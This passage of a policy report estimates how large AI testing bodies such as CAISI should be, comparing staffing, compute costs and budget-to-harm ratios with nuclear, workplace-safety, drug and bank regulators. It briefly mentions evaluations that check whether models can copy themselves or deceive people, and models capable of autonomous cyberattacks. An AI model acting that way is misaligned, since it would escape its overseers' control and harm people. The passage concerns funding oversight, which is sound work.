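Estimating staffing from the number of releases requires knowing how much work each release involves. To find out, Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet in early 2024 to experts in auditing advanced AI and received 11 responses, including three from AI companies and three from regulators' audit teams. The experts estimated the people and weeks needed for each part of an audit of one model or one significant update, such as the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3. The estimated ranges are 80 per cent confidence intervals for what testing would need one to three years later if the risks proved serious.

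Four kinds of test dominate the total, and the experts put each at 10 to 100 people for a month:

- Specialists in, for example, biological weapons try to draw dangerous help out of the model.
- Testers give the model extra software and tools to see whether it can copy itself, deceive people or carry out a dangerous project.
- Researchers run experiments on how people use the model and are affected by it.
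- Researchers use pilot studies or simulations to estimate its effects on society.

The other tasks take much less staff time. Automated benchmarks (standard sets of questions) take one to three people for a week, and judging all the evidence takes three to 20 people for a month.

Suppose there are six firms, the number Stein and colleagues assumed when they estimated how concentrated the industry was, and each makes four major releases a year, which is this report's own assumption. Running a single kind of adversarial test on all 24 releases would then take 240 to 2,400 person-months a year, or 20 to 200 full-time staff.

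| Work done on each release | Person-months per release | Full-time staff for 24 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of adversarial test | 10–100 | 20–200 |
| All four large tests | 40–400 | 80–800 |
| The four tests plus benchmarks, documentation, judging and management | 47–429 | 90–860 |
| All of that plus governance, data and security audits | 54–457 | 110–910 |

The calculation also assumes that every release gets a full assessment, that no work on one release can be reused for the next, and that one public body does everything. It further assumes that staff work 12 productive months a year, that releases arrive evenly, and that the 2024 estimates still hold. Several of these assumptions are certainly wrong, and some make the result too high while others make it too low.

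If an update needs only half as much testing as the first release of the year, each firm makes the equivalent of 2.5 full releases instead of four. The four large tests would then require 50 to 500 people. Dividing the work differently would save more staff. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the sensitive adversarial tests and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public supervision. A body that ran the two adversarial tests and judged only those results would need about 46 to 440 people, or fewer if the American and British institutes shared the releases between them.

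Uneven release timing, however, increases the number of staff needed. The four tests take 40 to 400 people for a month, so two releases in the same month need twice that number. AI companies often release models within weeks of their competitors. An institute staffed for the annual average would face a queue several times a year, and a developer might not wait for its model to be tested.

The range is wide enough to support almost any opinion about CAISI. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $15 million pays for 60 people and no computing. That is enough people for one adversarial test of every release if the staffing needed is near the low end of the range, but far too few for the four large tests. Adding up the four low estimates probably gives too low a minimum for the total, because independent estimates would rarely all turn out at their lowest. However, the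 experts may share the same mistakes, in which case this reasoning fails.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a check on the low end of the 20-to-200 range. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. Its staffing is close to the bottom of the range, even though it does roughly one kind of test and doesn't test every major release.

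Coverage can also be measured by counting published reports. Against 24 major releases, CAISI's four evaluation reports for fiscal 2026 would cover one in six, and the eight that NIST hopes for in 2027 would cover one in three. CAISI may not publish all of its testing, so the real coverage could be higher.

Unlike an estimate scaled by revenue, this one doesn't change if AI companies' sales double and they release the same number of models.

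### The rising cost of a test

Staff estimates from 2024 leave out the computing power used to test AI agents, which has since become expensive. Most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the British institute AISI raised this limit step by step and found that scores kept rising.

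Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in the institute's cybersecurity suite only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also raised the institute's estimate of the longest cyber task that the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability, from about two hours of human work to about 14. A regulator with a small testing budget would have concluded that the same models were much less dangerous.

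The institute asks whether testers could predict expensive results from cheaper runs, because "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a test suite has 100 tasks, the agent tries each ten times, and tokens cost an average of $5 per million. Testing one release would cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $250,000 at 50 million. At the higher figure, testing 24 releases a year would cost $6 million, or 40 per cent of CAISI's budget, for one kind of risk.

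Token prices have been falling, and developers may give testers free access, so the actual cost could be much smaller. Extra computing also doesn't always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But the institute also found that the computing an agent needs rises nearly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. Testing each model therefore costs more as models take on longer tasks, and the same budget per model would not give a regulator the same capacity relative to need a few years later.

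### Inspectors per worker

Labour inspection has had an official ratio of this kind for two decades. Convention No. 81, a 1947 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, requires governments to employ enough inspectors but doesn't specify how many. Governments must consider the number, size and nature of workplaces, the number of workers, the complexity of the law, and practical matters such as how inspectors travel.

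In 2006 the ILO's staff proposed to its Governing Body a benchmark of one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, one per 15,000 in industrialising economies, one per 20,000 in economies in transition and one per 40,000 in the least developed countries. They chose workers because governments didn't have comparable figures for workplaces, whereas most could count workers. The ratio caught on because it was easy to use, and the US Department of Labor has long cited it when judging other countries' efforts against child labour.

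The benchmark ignores most of the factors in the ILO's own convention, so a country of miners gets the same target as a country of office workers. Workers in poor countries usually face more dangerous conditions, but the benchmark gives those countries a target of a quarter as many inspectors per worker as rich countries. The difference evidently reflects what governments could afford. Many workers in poor countries have informal jobs that inspectors rarely reach, and including them in the denominator can change the ratio severalfold.

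Inspectors' jobs also differ between countries. In *Root-Cause Regulation* (2018), Michael Piore and Andrew Schrank contrast American inspectors, who each enforce a narrow set of rules, with inspectors in France, Spain and Latin America, who enforce the whole labour code. The AFL-CIO, an American union federation, has counted roughly one workplace-safety inspector for every 85,000 workers, about an eighth of the ILO's target for a rich country. That count leaves out the officials who enforce wage law, whom a French count would include.

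The ILO's ratio of one inspector per 10,000 workers does not give a sensible staff size for an AI regulator, whether one counts the developers' employees or their users. If the leading developers employed 50,000 people in total and a billion people used their products, the regulator would need five inspectors by the first count and 100,000 by the second. The ILO's experience still shows what can happen after an official body adopts a number. Its crude benchmark gave campaigners and governments a figure to cite, and it has lasted despite its faults because nobody has agreed on a better one.

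### Fees per user, reactor and application

Some regulators charge by the unit, and the trouble they have had with their fees shows how hard the counting is.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates its costs, about €45 million in the first round, and divides them among the services according to their average number of active users. No provider pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.

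Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. Meta complained that profitable companies were paying for loss-making ones, and TikTok that the Commission's method counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on a procedural ground. It held that the method of counting users was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation, instead of in the decisions that imposed the fees. The court didn't reject users as a basis for charging, and it left the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error.

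The NRC charges each operating reactor an annual fee of roughly $5 million and bills separately, at about $320 an hour in fiscal 2025, for work such as reviewing a licence application. Charging every reactor the same annual fee was reasonable when nearly all of them were large. Companies are now designing reactors a tenth of the size, for which $5 million could be ruinous, so in 2016 the NRC adopted a sliding scale for small modular reactors. The fee rises with the reactor's licensed heat output, and several small units on one site can share a single fee.

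The FDA charges drug companies a fee for each application. In fiscal 2026 the fee was $4,682,003 for a new drug with clinical data and half that for one without. The number of applications varies, but reviewers must be paid every year. Since fiscal 2018 the FDA has therefore aimed to raise only 20 per cent of this fee income from applications and the other 80 per cent from an annual fee on approved products, which was $442,213 each in 2026. Congress made that change after 25 years of drug fees, in an industry whose products take about a decade to develop.

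AI releases would be a much less steady source of income than drug applications. Spreading CAISI's $15 million over 24 releases would cost developers $625,000 per release, while charging the FDA's full application fee for each would raise $112 million. Either fee would give developers a reason to combine several updates into one release or to call a substantial change a minor one. An annual charge per developer would avoid that and also pay for oversight of models that a company never releases.

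## Expected harm as the denominator

An annual fee per developer would pay for a regulator but would not determine how large it should be. People count developers, or measure their sales and spending, largely as proxies for the harm AI might cause. Dividing the regulator's budget by expected harm avoids these proxies. But nobody can look up expected harm, because it depends partly on events that have never happened.

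For example, an industry with a 50 per cent chance each year of a $100 million accident and a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion one has an expected harm of $150 million a year ($50 million plus $100 million). Residual harm is the expected harm that remains under present regulation. It is the right quantity for setting a budget because it is the only harm that extra money could reduce.

### The best budget for a given harm

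Call the residual harm E and the regulator's budget B. Suppose that raising the budget by one per cent lowers the harm by ε per cent, whatever the size of the budget. One per cent of the budget costs B ÷ 100 and prevents εE ÷ 100 of harm, so each extra dollar prevents

εE ÷ B

dollars of harm. While this is above one, a bigger budget saves more than it costs. When it is below one, the government could cut the budget and lose less than it saved. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of harm:

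B = εE

Expected harm is the most principled denominator because the derivation implies that the regulator's need rises in proportion to it. A critic who uses revenue or the number of firms has to assume that need rises in proportion to them. In the earlier model of need, the derived result corresponds to no fixed cost, β = 1 and c = ε.

Two regulators should have the same ratio of budget to residual harm only if money is equally effective at reducing harm in both industries. Suppose each has a budget equal to one per cent of its industry's residual harm. If ε is 0.01 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the first has exactly the right budget, while an extra dollar for the second would prevent $20 of harm.

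In the expression εE ÷ B, E is importance, ε is tractability and 1/B is neglectedness, the three factors in the effective altruists' framework. A ratio of budget to harm uses only B and E, so it leaves out tractability.

Multiplying today's harm by ε gives too large a budget, because harm falls as the budget grows. Suppose a regulator has $50 million, residual harm is $2 billion and ε is 0.1, so an extra dollar prevents $4 of harm. Multiplying $2 billion by 0.1 suggests a budget of $200 million, but the budget equals ε times the remaining harm at about $176 million, when harm has fallen to $1.76 billion. In general, the budget should grow by a factor of (εE ÷ B)^(1 ÷ (1 + ε)), where E and B are today's harm and budget.

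### A million deaths

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. Economists estimate it from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or how much extra wage they demand to accept a small increase. If people would pay $1,420 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The $14.2 million is the official figure for 2025 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

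At $14.2 million per death, a disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $14.2 trillion, before counting any damage to property or the economy. Expected harm depends on the yearly probability of such a disaster. The table uses CAISI's $15 million as the present budget and gives the best budget for two values of ε.

| Yearly probability | Expected harm per year | CAISI's budget as a share | Best budget if ε is 0.01 | Best budget if ε is 0.1 |
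|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.42 billion | 1.1% | $14 million | $116 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14.2 billion | 0.11% | $139 million | $939 million |
| 1 in 100 | $142 billion | 0.011% | $1.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

Someone who accepts the top row's figures and the lower ε should conclude that CAISI's budget is about right, while someone who accepts the bottom row's and the higher ε should want a regulator about eight times the size of the NRC. The $100 million that Obernolte proposed and then withdrew would be the right amount for a 1 in 10,000 risk if ε is about 0.1. The calculation needs no separate term for companies' own safety work, because that work has already reduced the remaining harm.

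Uncertainty about the value of a life affects expected harm much less than uncertainty about the probability. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of a little over two, while the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 100. Experts' estimates differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists public estimates of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, ranging from under 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to over 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

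A sceptic can reasonably say that a denominator this uncertain is useless, since anyone can get the answer they want by choosing a probability. One partial reply is that uncertainty about a probability doesn't justify using the lowest estimate. A legislator who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100 should use the average, about 1 in 920. That raises expected harm to $15.5 billion, 11 times the figure for the lower risk alone, and raises the best budget to about $1 billion if ε is 0.1. But the average depends almost entirely on the pessimistic estimate, so the legislator has to be careful about whose estimates to include.

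The other reply is to work backwards and ask what annual probability of AI killing a million Americans would make the present budget right. For CAISI's $15 million, it is about 1 in 95,000 if ε is 0.1, or 1 in 9,500 if ε is 0.01. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher should want CAISI to have more money. Judging whether the probability is above a threshold is easier than estimating it exactly, though the threshold still depends on ε.

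### How much harm the money prevents

No one has estimated ε for AI testing, and there are few estimates for any regulator. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's work on American bank supervisors allows two rough estimates. Their result for doubling the hours spent on a bank implies an ε of about 0.8, and their estimate of what a larger staff would have achieved around the 2007–09 crisis implies about 0.26.

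Bank supervisors can make a bank raise capital or stop paying dividends. CAISI lacks such powers, so its work prevents harm only if the developer or another part of the government acts on the results. An ε of 0.1 or less is therefore a sensible guess.

One objection to any argument from the size of a danger is that a harm, however large, is no reason to fund a regulator that can do nothing about it. The expected harm from an asteroid strike might be enormous, but a bigger budget for the FAA wouldn't reduce it. The rule B = εE already allows for this, because the best budget is zero when ε is zero. The objection does count against people who quote only E, and it is serious for AI because much of the danger may come from models trained in other countries or stolen by criminals.

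Stronger powers can also justify a larger budget. In the table's middle row, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the best budget from $139 million to $939 million. A law that let CAISI delay the release of a dangerous model could therefore strengthen the case for funding the agency, even if the danger stayed the same.

### What economists say society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches the same rule for a whole society. In his model, one representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of, say, ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The best division satisfies

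s ÷ (1 − s) = ε × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The last two terms multiplied together are the expected harm. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for ε, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for v ($10 million divided by consumption of about $56,000 a head). The product is 1.8 per cent, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP could be optimal.

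Jones's fuller model assumes that money could remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

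The 15.8 per cent figure is inconsistent with the paper's own inputs. Jones calculates that removing all the risk that money can remove would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, but would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, roughly four times as much. The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. With both measured in years, the first dollar returns only 30 to 40 cents in the baseline case, and the best spending is zero.

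The same correction divides the simpler estimate by ten. A 1 per cent risk over ten years is 0.1 per cent a year, and 0.01 × 0.1% × 180 is 0.18 per cent of consumption, or about $33 billion a year for the United States, which is still more than 2,000 times CAISI's budget.

The two corrected answers, zero and $33 billion, come from different assumptions about the first few billion dollars. In the fuller model, early dollars remove hardly more risk than later ones, and it would take trillions to make much difference. A constant ε makes early dollars far more productive, since a one per cent increase in a tiny budget costs very little. The constant ε seems to better describe a field where many basic tests don't exist yet, but neither assumption rests on data. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP,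 more than $310 billion a year. Jones added that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected sums support that second claim if ε is at least 0.01, but they don't support the 1 per cent figure.

Growiec and Prettner instead imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity and can pay to remove the risk from AI completely. The planner compares a future in which AI takes over the economy safely and growth accelerates with one in which it may kill everyone, either at once or later. The choice depends heavily on how much happiness extra wealth brings. If the happiness that wealth can bring has an upper limit, as most evidence on people's attitudes to risk suggests, even explosive growth can't make up for much danger. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a 3 per cent discount rate, the planner would accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction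 was below 0.28 per cent.

Their best-known result assumes that happiness keeps rising with wealth for ever, which is more favourable to AI. The planner faces a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone immediately and a further 1 per cent chance that it does so after 50 years. To remove both risks, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year for ever. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the figure is 25 per cent.

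Growiec and Prettner's two 1 per cent risks apply only if AI has already taken over, so their description of these risks as consistent with LeCun's very low estimate is misleading. In their illustration of LeCun's view, such powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and then a 1 per cent chance of taking over, so the overall risk is about 0.01 per cent. Including those two steps cuts the planner's payment from 25 per cent of consumption to about 0.14 per cent, or some $26 billion a year for the United States. This payment is for removing the risk entirely. It corresponds to E in the rule, and the right amount to spend would be lower unless spending could eliminate the risk.

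Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, come closest to the way a finance ministry would reason. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the world's people, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. That is about 1.6 times the cost.

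A return of 1.6 leaves little margin, because many government projects cost more or achieve less than planned. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, which would put the return above five. Adding a higher value of life and a 3 per cent discount rate would put it above 20. The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is their judgement, which they defend by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

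Their figure for AI is more useful for CAISI than the total. Most of the $400 billion would go on biological defences, including wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. They put AI safety and governance at up to $10 billion over the decade, or about $1 billion a year, which would include research grants as well as testing. This is a quick cost estimate that doesn't use the rule B = εE, so it is a coincidence that it comes close to the middle row of the table with an ε of 0.1.

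### Harm abroad and in the future

Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives, and 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so a government that cared only about them would still have reason to pay.

Counting foreign deaths at the American value per life would make expected harm about 25 times as high for a disaster that killed in proportion to population, because Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people. Britain has less than 1 per cent, so almost all the lives that UK AISI might save are abroad. If every government counts only its own citizens, each will spend too little for the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that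 shared the cost.

Counting future generations can raise the figure without limit, depending on how many people one expects to live. In one of Jones's variations, the planner cares about as many future people as are alive today, which triples the value of survival. Shulman and Thornley warn governments against going much further. If governments treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. The practical choice when setting a regulator's budget is to leave future people out of the main calculation, because a factor of three is small compared with the disagreement over probabilities.

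### Smaller and more frequent harms

Most of the harm that AI does in an ordinary year will be far smaller than extinction, and some of it is easier to estimate. Pandemics are an intermediate case. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and they note that pandemics as bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If AI made it easier to build a pathogen and raised that risk by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent, expected harm would rise by $16 billion a year. CAISI's budget is 0.09 per cent of that. The increase of a tenth is an assumption, but the cost and frequency are based on past pandemics.

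Cyberattacks and fraud happen every year, so police and insurers can count the losses. But they have to separate the harm that AI adds from crimes that people would have committed anyway. An attacker who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email might have written a slightly worse one without it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds $5 billion a year to American losses. With an ε of 0.1, the best budget for a body in CAISI's position would be about $360 million, without any allowance for catastrophe. But the police, banking regulators and consumer protection agencies also work to reduce those losses, so if the denominator includes fraud, the numerator should include some of their budgets too.

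### Mines and other workplaces

Workplace safety is a good test of the method because officials count deaths every year and the United States has two separate regulators. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) covers mines, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most other private workplaces. The two agencies have almost the same number of staff, according to each one's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

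OSHA's budget comes to $3.85 for each worker it covers, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, which implies that it covers about 163 million. Injuries killed 5,070 American workers in 2024, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). The table's mining figures of 320,000 miners and 30 deaths a year are approximate. The last row values each death at $14.2 million.

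| | MSHA (mines) | OSHA (general workplaces) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, fiscal 2026 | $387.8 million | $629.3 million |
| Staff | 1,635 | 1,639 |
| Workers | About 320,000 | About 163 million |
| Budget per worker | About $1,200 | $3.85 |
| Deaths from injuries per year | About 30 | About 5,040 |
| Budget per death | About $13 million | About $125,000 |
| Budget as a share of expected harm | 91% | 0.9% |

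MSHA has about 315 times as much money per worker as OSHA and about 100 times as much per death. Dividing by deaths narrows the gap only by a factor of three, because miners are about three times as likely as other workers to die on the job. (The World Socialist Web Site (2026), citing the AFL-CIO, gives a higher rate of 13.8 deaths per 100,000 workers for mining combined with oil and gas.) The greater danger of mining therefore explains very little of the difference in funding. Much more of it comes from the law, which requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whereas OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years.

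Under the rule B = εE, MSHA's budget would be right only if ε were about 0.91. An extra one per cent, or $3.9 million, would have to prevent 0.27 deaths a year, or about one every four years. OSHA's budget would be right if ε were only 0.009. An extra one per cent, or $6.3 million, would have to prevent 0.44 deaths a year among the 163 million workers it covers. OSHA's requirement looks much easier to meet, which suggests that an extra dollar would do more good at OSHA.

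MSHA is not necessarily overfunded, because a good regulator reduces the expected harm its budget is measured against. In 1978, the agency's first full year, 242 miners died in accidents. With that many deaths, today's budget would be 11 per cent of expected harm instead of 91 per cent. If Congress took the rise as a sign of waste and cut the budget, deaths could increase again. In principle, ε accounts for this, since an agency whose inspections hold down a serious danger will have a high ε, but someone who looks only at the ratio will miss it.

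Recent experience is little help in measuring ε for mines. MSHA's staff fell from 2,152 in 2017 to 1,635 in 2026. If ε were 0.91 and nothing else had changed, harm would have risen by more than a quarter. Instead, the injury rate fell to a ten-year low in 2025, although deaths rose that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026). This is weak evidence for a lower ε, since mining companies may have become safer for other reasons. Even a generous budget may not cover the agency's legal duties. El Semanario (2026) quotes the AFL-CIO's finding that MSHA has too few inspectors to carry out all the inspections the law requires.

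The death counts for both agencies are also incomplete. The AFL-CIO estimates that diseases caused by work kill 135,000 Americans a year. Including them would cut OSHA's budget per death to about $4,500. Some of those people are former miners with lung disease, so MSHA's figure would fall as well. OSHA's figure would rise, however, if the calculation excluded road crashes, which cause many deaths at work and which OSHA has little control over, and included what some states spend on their own inspectors. These problems arise even with decades of death records, so an estimate of AI's expected harm will be far rougher.

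### Risk in European bank fees

Some regulators use risk in their funding without estimating expected harm. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's banks, charges them the full cost of supervision. The ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* explains how it divides the cost among the 113 largest payers. It splits 10 per cent equally, with a discount for the smallest, and divides the rest according to each bank's total assets and total risk exposure, weighted equally. Risk exposure weights a bank's assets and activities by how risky they are, so a loan to a struggling company counts for more than a government bond.

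The ECB expects to spend €677 million on these banks in 2026. Based on the latest totals for assets and risk exposure, a bank with €500 billion of assets and average riskiness would pay a fee of about €12.9 million. A bank of the same size with twice the risk exposure would pay about €19 million, 48 per cent more. If the fee were based on assets alone, both banks would pay the same amount.

Risk determines each bank's share of the fees, but not the total. The total rose 1.4 per cent in 2025, to €690 million, according to the ECB's *Total annual fees*, while the banks' combined risk exposure rose 3.4 per cent. The ECB attributes the increase in its costs to stress tests, a new law on digital resilience and investment in IT.

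The method works because banks already calculate their risk exposure under detailed rules, and supervisors check the results. To charge AI developers this way, a government would first need an agreed measure of how dangerous each model is. Training compute, which the EU and California use in their thresholds, is closer to total assets than to risk exposure, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they will help a user do.

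## Which denominator fits a young, fast-growing, concentrated industry

No government has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so anyone who wants a capacity ratio today must choose among imperfect denominators. The table compares them. Its last two columns give the older regulator's ratio divided by the AI body's, so a figure below one means that the AI body is better resourced. The expected-harm row assumes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that AI kills a million Americans, and it has no British entry because the assumption covers only American deaths.

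| Denominator | CAISI | UK AISI | Comparator | Comparator ÷ CAISI | Comparator ÷ UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw budget) | $15 million | $88 million | NRC, $971.5 million | 65 | 11 |
| Revenue, electricity at wholesale prices | 0.011% | 0.067% | NRC, 2.8% | 240 | 41 |
| Revenue, electricity at retail prices | 0.011% | 0.067% | NRC, 0.97% | 85 | 14 |
| One year's capital spending | 0.0021% | 0.012% | NRC, 19% | Over 9,000 | About 1,600 |
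| Stock of capital | 0.00075% | 0.0044% | NRC, 0.1% | 130 | 23 |
| Research and development | 0.077% | 0.45% | FDA drug and device programmes, at least 0.7% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Developers or reactor sites | $3 million | $17.6 million | NRC, $18 million | 6 | 1 |
| Developers or financial firms | $3 million | $17.6 million | FCA, $25,000 | 1/120 | 1/700 |
| Expected harm | 0.11% | | OSHA, 0.9% | 8 | |

CAISI trails the NRC under every denominator, but the gap ranges from sixfold per firm to more than 9,000-fold per dollar of capital spending, so the choice of denominator changes the result by a factor of about 1,500. The choice can also determine whether UK AISI trails the NRC at all. UK AISI is level with the NRC per firm but 14 to 41 times behind it per dollar of revenue. Per dollar of research, it is not far behind the FDA.

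Two comparisons give the opposite result. CAISI has 120 times as much money per firm as the FCA, and if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, CAISI's budget is 1.1 per cent of expected harm, slightly above OSHA's share. The choice of regulator to compare against matters here as much as the denominator, since replacing the NRC with the FCA changes the per-firm result by a factor of 720.

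Staff numbers give the same order. The NRC has 22 times as many staff as the EU AI Office. It has 84 times as many per dollar of revenue (at wholesale prices), about 3,300 times as many per dollar of capital spending, and twice as many per firm.

### A short record of sales and accidents

An industry can be dangerous before it earns much. OpenAI's revenue for 2022 was a reported $28 million (You and Bye), and its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At the aviation rate of 29 auditors per billion dollars of revenue, OpenAI would have gone from one auditor to 29 in about a year, partly because it had packaged its models as a chatbot. Compute spending was the better early signal, since Anthropic spent ten times its revenue on compute in 2023.

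Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2026. IFP describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a marked jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Within days of their release, the White House hastily assembled a task force. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. Regulators could not have predicted the jump from sales of earlier models.

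Expected harm is also a weaker denominator for a young industry, because a short record without a catastrophe is little evidence of safety. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 53 per cent a year, four years would still pass without one about one time in 20. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Estimates of harm therefore have to come from judgement and tests of what models can do, and a regulator needs some capacity before it can supply either.

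### The budget calendar

Officials set budgets well before they spend the money. If they choose a budget that gives the right ratio today, the denominator grows g-fold a year and the money arrives L years later, then

ratio on arrival = intended ratio ÷ g^L

If a regulator's budget is set 18 months before its year starts, a denominator that triples every year will have grown about 5.2-fold (3^1.5) by then, leaving the regulator with about a fifth of the intended ratio.

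| Denominator | Growth a year | Fall in the ratio after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the 2025 pace | 4.7-fold | 10-fold |
| Any denominator that triples yearly | 3-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| Capital spending of the big technology companies | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Steady | None |

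For CAISI, 18 months is a fair guess at the lag. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows that in June 2026 Congress was still working on fiscal 2027, while preparation of fiscal 2028 had already begun. Fiscal 2028 starts in October 2027. If revenue tripled every year from June 2026, it would be four times as large by the start of that fiscal year and 12 times as large by the end. Congress adds further delays. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the year it is meant to fund.

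IFP points out that the White House prepared its fiscal 2027 request for CAISI before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Gates and Szakal put that request at $28 million, up from $11 million (NIST's written submission lists $27 million). If industry revenue tripled in a year, CAISI's budget would fall as a share of revenue despite growing 2.5 times.

CAISI does not necessarily need to grow as fast as AI revenue. You and Bye separate two sources of revenue growth: progress, when models become able to do new things, and diffusion, when more people use what already exists. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow. In that case, a tester would have less new work each year, even as its budget fell relative to revenue. You and Bye also calculate, "very naively", that growth of threefold a year would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy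 in about six years. A regulator that kept the NRC's wholesale ratio would by then cost the equivalent of 2.8 per cent of today's world economy.

Revenue and capital spending are poor bases for a regulator's budget in a fast-growing industry, though a sudden change in either is a good reason to review the budget. The number of models is steadier, but it doesn't reflect the rising cost of testing each one.

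### Few firms, each of them large

If two of the five leading developers merged, CAISI's budget per developer would rise from $3 million to $3.75 million, although the merged company would sell the same products. Dividing by the number of firms therefore makes a regulator look better funded as the industry concentrates, even if its budget stays the same.

Stein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about need, arguing that public capacity should rise with an industry's concentration as well as its size and risk. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For AI they assumed six firms and a score of 1,875, above nuclear power's 1,500. The autumn run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI give a score of about 5,000, leaving out Google and Meta, whose AI sales are hard to separate. One reason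 to accept their conclusion is that private auditors with only a handful of possible clients have little independence from them. Another is that a serious failure at one firm would affect a large part of the market.

The count also depends on the industry staying concentrated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that regulators had probably relied on having only a few leading companies to track. He expected many more companies to produce frontier models if progress came less from ever larger training runs and more from techniques such as "reasoning" at the time of use. Nearly two years later, revenue is still concentrated, but that is weak evidence that capability is too, because developers of free open-weight models can be close to the frontier and earn little. If the number of frontier developers rose from five to 20, CAISI's budget per developer would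 fall from $3 million to $750,000.

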